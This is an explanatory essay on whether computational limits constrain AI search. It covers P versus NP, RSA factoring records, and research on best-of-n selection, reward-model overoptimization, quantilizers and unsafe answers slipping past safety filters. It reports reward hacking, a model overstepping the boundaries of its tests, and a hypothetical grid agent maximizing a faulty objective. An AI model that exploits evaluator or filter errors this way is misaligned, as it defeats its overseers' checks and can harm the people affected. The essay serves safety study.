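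In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a limit that doesn't depend on P differing from NP. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, or matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix both have an enormous number of terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that calculates it in about n³ steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. The new theorem, VP ≠ VNP, shows that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n.

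Progress on this was fast. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had included a lower bound of order n⁴/log n, and only for formulas, which cannot reuse intermediate results. Anthropic's bound of November is:

2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))

where Ω hides another constant. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, with that constant set to 1, this comes to about 3 million operations. Merely reading the matrix takes a million. The best known method needs around 10³⁰⁰, so the proof leaves almost the whole range open. A general computer can also do things that addition and multiplication alone cannot, such as examining the digits of a number, and Fortnow thinks that P versus NP remains far out of reach. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP by one point, to 96%.

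Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which the proved minimum number of operations matches the number the best method uses. OpenAI showed in October that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and in November that no arithmetic method can do better. This limit will last, but it is mild, since a computer with a million times the power can multiply matrices about 460 times as wide in the same time.

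### Fortnow's "Optiland"

In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow argues that AI is already delivering most of what people hoped for from P = NP, while secret codes remain unbroken. He calls this situation Optiland.

SAT solvers are one example, and mathematics is a more recent one. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, a computer could find a reasonably short formal proof of any theorem that has one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI would be finding proofs within five years. He now asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't do by other means.

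OpenAI's October model is still far from a practical method for every problem in NP. It solved or made progress on about 10% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. A practical method for every problem in NP would have settled all those with short proofs, and it would never fail on an unlucky case. The 10% figure doesn't measure the gap exactly, because some of the remaining problems may have no short proof and the model had only about three hours for each problem.

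Fortnow's Optiland counts against the bounded-search objection. If he is right, search can become very powerful in practice even though every theoretical limit still holds. He makes an exception for encryption, which is also where growing computing power has been tested most directly against a hard problem.

### Factoring

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Researchers have published such numbers as challenges for decades. Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that the 829-bit record set in February 2020 lasted until Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on September 3, 2026. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number sixteen days later, using Claude and idle GPUs.

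A blind search would divide the number by every candidate up to its square root. The record-holders used the number field sieve, which exploits a pattern. To factor 91, for example, someone can notice that:

91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13

The sieve collects millions of partial clues and combines them into two squares that play the same role for a huge number. For a number N, its cost grows roughly as:

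e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

| Size of number | Cost with the sieve | Cost with blind search |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 | about 90,000 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 1,024 bits | about 200 | about 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2,048 bits | about 2 × 10¹¹ | about 3 × 10¹⁸³ |

Going from an 829-bit to an 896-bit RSA number multiplied the computation needed to factor it by 6 or 7. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook equates the security of an 862-bit RSA key with that of a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. Blind search for the 862-bit number's factors would cover about 2⁴³¹ candidates, so the number field sieve reduces the work by a factor of more than 2³⁵⁰.

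The remaining work still grows quickly as the numbers get longer. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that the 2,048-bit numbers in common use are about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard as the record, and attributes the September results to faster engineering. By the same formula, a million times the computing power would raise the record only to about 1,480 bits. If the computing power available for the task grew 2.5-fold a year, as that of leading AI supercomputers did until 2025, reaching 2,048 bits would take about 26 years. Longer keys also add much more work for attackers than for users. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the sieve's work about a billion times as great but slows the key owner's calculations only about eightfold.

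These estimates assume that attackers keep using the sieve. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that it is NP-hard, so it could be easy even if P differs from NP. In theory, a large quantum computer could factor numbers easily by exploiting a repeating pattern in the arithmetic.

Better ideas have begun to make RSA easier to attack. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found methods that need less computation to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a forgery method that avoids factoring and is practical against 1,024-bit keys.

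Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that unreleased models at both companies had helped researchers find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the models and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If RSA is affected, the 26-year estimate could be far too long, because it accounts only for the effect of growing computing power on a method that attackers may no longer need.

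The replacements use different mathematics, some of which AI has also examined. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review reported breaks, assesses a new quantum attack on codes built from highly regular grids of points called structured lattices. At the key sizes in use, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that regularity, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure.

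### Who chooses the problem

Limits on search are most likely to last for problems with no clues to guide the search. A system that has to guess a long random key for a sound cipher will still fail with a million times the computing power. Habryka's hash function is another such problem. The neural networks that Steinhardt used in reply belong with the problems whose worst cases seldom arise.

NP-hardness supports the objection much less strongly, because it guarantees only that some cases are hard. Someone building a barrier can choose those cases. Cryptographers do this when they generate keys at random from a family in which nearly every key seems hard to break, and Adams's proposed barriers around AI would need the same property. An AI looking for a harmful plan, by contrast, can drop any plan that depends on a hard case and look for one that depends on an easy case.

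## Whether wider search finds harmful extremes

Even if an AI avoids every plan that depends on solving a hard problem, it may still pick a harmful plan that scores well. In experiments where the bad outcome is a poor answer, sampling a few hundred options can be enough for the AI to choose a bad one that scores well on the proxy. There is much less evidence about how wide a search must be before it selects a catastrophic plan.

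### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that every draft slogan is worth 5 points to the company, and that the scoring program's error is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A single draft scores 5 on average. If the company picks the higher-scoring of two drafts, the winner scores 6 unless both errors are −1, so the average winning score is 5.5. With ten drafts, the winner scores 6 more than 99.9% of the time. The program's scores are accurate on average across all drafts, but they tend to be too high for the winners, which are still worth only 5. This is the optimizer's curse that worries Turner and Baker. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

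Search still helps if the drafts really differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If both have an average of zero, an option with a given proxy score has an average true score of:

proxy score × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

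If the two variances are equal, the winner's true score is on average half its measured score. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best of 1,000 drafts has a measured score of about 4.6 and a true score of about 2.3. For the best of a million, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. The company gets a better slogan from the wider search, though it is more disappointed because the slogan falls further short of its measured score. Errors of this kind never make more search harmful, so if the true score falls as search widens, there must be another cause.

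### At most n times the harm

Best-of-n can return only options that the generator proposes, which limits how much harm selection can add. Let p(x) be the chance that a single draw is option x. Then:

chance that best-of-n returns x ≤ chance that x is among the n draws ≤ n × p(x)

The last step holds because x has n opportunities to appear, each with probability p(x). Multiplying by the harm that x would do and adding up over all options gives:

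expected harm from best-of-n ≤ n × expected harm from one draw

This limit holds however bad the evaluator is. In the slogan example, one draft in ten million makes a false medical claim. If such a claim costs the company $1 million, the expected harm from a single draft is 10 cents. With 1,024 drafts, it is at most about $102. With ten million drafts, the limit is $1 million, which gives no protection because it equals the full cost of the claim. The expected harm is then about $632,000 if the evaluator always scores false claims highest. If the evaluator's scores were unrelated to false claims, the expected harm would stay at 10 cents for any number of drafts.

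Khalaf and colleagues' formula for the effect of selection shows where the limit comes from. If u is the share of the generator's options that score below x, best-of-n multiplies the probability of x by:

n × u^(n−1)

With ten draws, an option that the evaluator ranks at the very top becomes ten times as likely to be selected, while one in the middle becomes about 50 times less likely. The limit is therefore nearly exact when the evaluator ranks the harmful options at the top. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) constructs an example in which a harmful option wins whenever it is drawn. If its probability is one in a million per draw, a thousand draws select it 0.09995% of the time, just under the limit of 0.1%.

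A small search budget provides this protection, which weakens in direct proportion as the budget grows. If the cost of an option falls 13-fold a year, as in the fastest recent estimate, the limit for a buyer with a fixed budget rises by the same factor.

How much this matters depends on how often the generator produces harmful draws. If one draw in a thousand would do serious harm, the guarantee provides no assurance after a thousand draws. If the chance per draw is 10⁻³⁰, the chance of any harmful draw stays below one in 10¹⁵ even after 10¹⁴ draws.

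The limit also assumes that every draw comes from the same generator, so a guided search can reach a harmful option much faster than the formula allows. Wachi and colleagues say such a search may amplify an evaluator's errors more than independent draws do, but they have not measured this. Training the generator on the evaluator's scores changes p(x).

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer, whose limit doesn't weaken as its computing budget grows. It ranks the generator's options by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. If one in a billion of the trading plans people normally come up with would cause a crash, a quantilizer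 that picks from the top 1% would choose such a plan at most once in ten million times.

The reason is that a quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as the generator does. If it draws N options and picks at random from the best qN, the chance that it picks x is at most:

N × p(x) × 1/(qN) = p(x)/q

The number of options drawn, N, cancels out of the limit on expected harm. With q at 1%, the limit is 100 times the generator's own expected harm, whether the system draws ten thousand options or ten billion.

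Taylor also proved that no method gets a higher average score than a quantilizer under the same cap, as Ryan Carey recounts in *When to use quantilization* (2019). If no option may become more than 100 times as likely as the generator makes it, the highest average score comes from giving the best option all the probability the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is a quantilizer with q at 1%. On average, its choice beats 99.5% of the generator's options, compared with about 99% for best-of-100, which has the same cap.

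Keeping this guarantee means forgoing most of the gains from a larger search budget. With normally distributed scores, the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million draws is typically 4.9 above it. With the heaviest tail from the earlier section on blind search, the top 1% average 20 and the best of a million is about 1,000. A company in a competitive market would find the larger gains hard to give up.

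The guarantee also has gaps. An agent that quantilizes each step separately can still end up with a very unusual plan. If it picks from the top half at each of 20 steps, some sequences become about a million times as likely as they would be under the generator alone. The generator also has to be fairly safe. If 1% of its plans are harmful and these are also the top 1% by score, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% will always pick a harmful plan. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a design to build.

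### True scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of what happens as search widens. Paying people to judge huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores from a language model with 6 billion parameters (weights) as the true ones. They trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers it would score higher, then used these as proxies in best-of-n. As n grew, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

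They measured the amount of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the chosen answers have shifted from the generator's usual ones. For best-of-n it is:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the true score's gain over a single draw followed:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α and β depend on the evaluator. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

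By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value, where KL is four times as large. If the gain peaked at 150 draws, for example, it would return to zero at about 26 million. The damage from oversearching therefore grows slowly on this curve, though 26 million draws is far beyond the tested range.

True scores were higher when the evaluator was larger or had been trained on more comparisons. A larger generator gained less from selection, but the gap between its proxy and true scores was about the same as for a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about stronger generators, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

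Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. Best-of-n then chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers also proved a limit on the true gain in a simplified model:

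true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true scores. Once KL exceeds the second term, further search cannot raise the limit and may reduce the true score. Since KL for best-of-n is close to ln n, the useful number of draws grows at most roughly in proportion to M.

In the experiments, the peak true score grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), though ln M fit nearly as well for the smallest evaluator. Growth is slow under either fit. In the simplified model, using 500 times as many comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

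If a growing search budget lets a company generate 13 times as many drafts each year as the year before, the company also needs at least about 13 times as many comparisons to make good use of them. People can't keep increasing their feedback at that rate for long. A stronger AI could supply it, but the evaluator would then learn that AI's mistakes.

### What decides the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under common conditions, the average true score has at most one turning point as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A curve still rising at the largest tested n could therefore turn down later, and if it did, it would not rise again.

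One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and an evaluator altered to misjudge only the 5% it rated highest. As the number of draws grew, the true score of the chosen answer rose and then fell. From about 50 draws on, a less greedy method, which sometimes picks an answer other than the top-rated one, scored up to about 10% higher than best-of-n. Fifty draws have a 92% chance of including at least one misjudged answer, so errors on a small share of answers can affect most searches.

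They also trained small evaluators on comparisons with 25% of the labels wrong and tested them on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each. Some evaluators showed the rise and fall. When an evaluator consistently favoured worse answers, it was best not to select among them.

Yano and colleagues explain the turning point as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with averages μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. With few draws, the averages decide the winner. With many, the spreads do, because the wider distribution produces more extreme scores. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, wrong answers start to win at around:

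n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

The table assumes that correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Draws before wrong answers catch up |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.25 | about 3,000 |
| 1.2 | about 270,000 |
| 1.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 or less | never |

A small improvement in the evaluator can therefore move the turning point from a few draws to more than anyone could run. We can't determine whether wider search will be harmful from a forecast of search budgets alone.

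Yano and colleagues tested this using Brown and colleagues' collection of 10,000 attempts per problem, which covers 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming. They used six leading evaluators to score the attempts. Correct answers had higher average scores, but with most evaluators, the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy rose steadily in some settings and levelled off or fell in others.

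They also built a rule for stopping early. After at least 32 draws, it fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stops if it estimates that the search has passed n*. It doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct. On problems where more search would eventually have favored wrong answers, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used fewer draws. Where more search kept helping, the rule didn't improve accuracy.

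### Unsafe answers that pass a filter

Many AI systems first remove answers that a safety filter rejects, then choose the highest-scoring one that is left. The filter mistakenly passes some unsafe answers, and a wide search gives the system more of them to choose from.

Wachi and colleagues tested this with 714 prompts from standard sets of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, generated 256 answers to each. One program filtered the answers for safety, another scored those that passed, and a third checked whether the chosen answer was actually unsafe.

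With an evaluator called Beaver, the share of chosen answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With a newer evaluator, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. Both evaluators ranked the same answers, screened by the same filter. Under either one, an unsafe answer was chosen in 1.6% of cases because no safe answer had passed the filter. The difference came from cases where both safe and unsafe answers had passed, in which Beaver ranked an unsafe one first much more often than Skywork did.

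The unsafe share grew about 1.5-fold with one evaluator and shrank with the other, although the n-fold limit would have allowed it to reach 100% long before 256 draws. The limit describes an evaluator that always prefers harm, and real evaluators can be far better.

Wider search can lead a system to choose unsafe candidates almost every time. In a simulation by the same researchers, 1% of candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, and the evaluator's errors were five times as variable for these as for safe ones. The share of unsafe choices rose from about 2% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws.

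### Pessimistic scoring

Developers can change the curve by marking down options that the evaluator is likely to misjudge. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the evaluator's internal representation of typical answers. When an answer is unusual, the network reproduces it badly, and the size of this error becomes a penalty:

pessimistic score = evaluator's score − λ × prediction error

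The number λ sets how strongly the system avoids unfamiliar answers.

They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small language model, using up to 512 draws per question. Each cell shows accuracy at the best number of draws, then at 512 draws.

| Benchmark | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
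| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Using the evaluator alone to choose among 512 draws (9 bits of selection) was enough to reduce accuracy by nearly 8 points on GSM8K and to almost zero on BigBench-Hard. On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy and prevented most of the decline. On the two harder benchmarks, the evaluator was so unreliable that ignoring it and choosing the most familiar-looking answer gave better results.

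For example, on a question about how much laundry two people do, the evaluator ranked a long, step-by-step solution first among 1,000 answers, even though it was wrong and didn't follow the required format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

The penalty is an outside constraint that steers an agent away from options that might fool its evaluator, roughly as Turner expects a reflective agent to steer itself. But because it detects unfamiliarity rather than harm, it could easily let through a harmful plan made of ordinary steps and might block an excellent but unusual one.

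Caution can also make results worse when the evaluator is good. Wachi and colleagues tested a different cautious method that limits how far selection can concentrate on a few high-scoring answers. With Skywork as the evaluator, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Hsu and colleagues therefore adjust the degree of caution to each prompt, using more when many answers score near the top.

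Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by how often a person or a strong model would prefer the chosen answer to one of the generator's ordinary answers. They prove that, by this standard, plain best-of-n is optimal if the developer picks the right n but can still go wrong if n is too large. They also give a variant that penalizes choosing an answer far more often than the generator proposes it, much as a quantilizer does, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

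More computing power therefore doesn't have to push a system past its turning point, because a developer can stop early, cap the selection or penalize unfamiliar options. But finding the right n usually requires some measurements of the true score, which are hardest to get for the tasks where a mistake would matter most.

### From wrong answers to catastrophes

A poor answer is a long way from a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish results that fall short of the best possible from those that leave people worse off than if they had never deployed the AI. Even the second kind can be minor, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how bad an outcome is, they compare it with two reference values. The baseline is what happens without the AI. The "orthogonal" value belongs to a world whose course has nothing to do with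 what people want, roughly as if nobody had ever improved it. One can put the comparison as a fraction:

(baseline − outcome) / (baseline − orthogonal value)

On a scale of harm from 0 to 1, a broken vase is close to 0, and an AI that undid everything people had achieved would score 1. A fall in accuracy from 79% to 72% on school mathematics would also score close to 0. It may not count as harm at all, since a tool that is right 72% of the time can still be useful.

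The experiments show that evaluators make errors and that searches of 5 to 16 bits can find them. This counts against the view that only an astronomically large search could reach a bad solution with a high score. But wrong answers are common among a small model's drafts, so even a small search gives a faulty evaluator many wrong answers to score. Nobody has measured how often a generator proposes a workable plan for a catastrophe. If the chance per draw is tiny, 512 draws can multiply it by at most 512.

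The chance that wider search finds harmful extremes also depends on training. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that a newer, stronger model overstepped the boundaries of its tests far less often than its predecessor, so search power alone does not determine the rate.

Greater competence, however, can make harmful extremes more likely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would probably cause minor problems at worst, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. A highly capable agent that maximizes a faulty measure of the grid's performance could do far more damage. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a faulty objective have been benign. In their model, though, making a fixed objective safe for a very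 capable agent would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want. This theoretical result depends on the model's conditions, but it is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' finding that the amount of feedback limits the value of more search.

Real plans are also much harder to evaluate than answers to mathematics questions, because the evaluator must predict how people and machines will respond over months. A search can select a plan because the proxy leaves out some harm, or because the evaluator wrongly predicts that the plan will work. Plans of the second kind mostly just fail. If 999 of every 1,000 overrated plans would just fail, a wide search will usually pick one of those, and people may notice the failure and investigate.

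This protection weakens as AI gets better at prediction. More accurate forecasts clear the top of the ranking of plans that wouldn't work, but they leave plans that would work but hurt people in ways the proxy doesn't measure, because those plans score well on the proxy.
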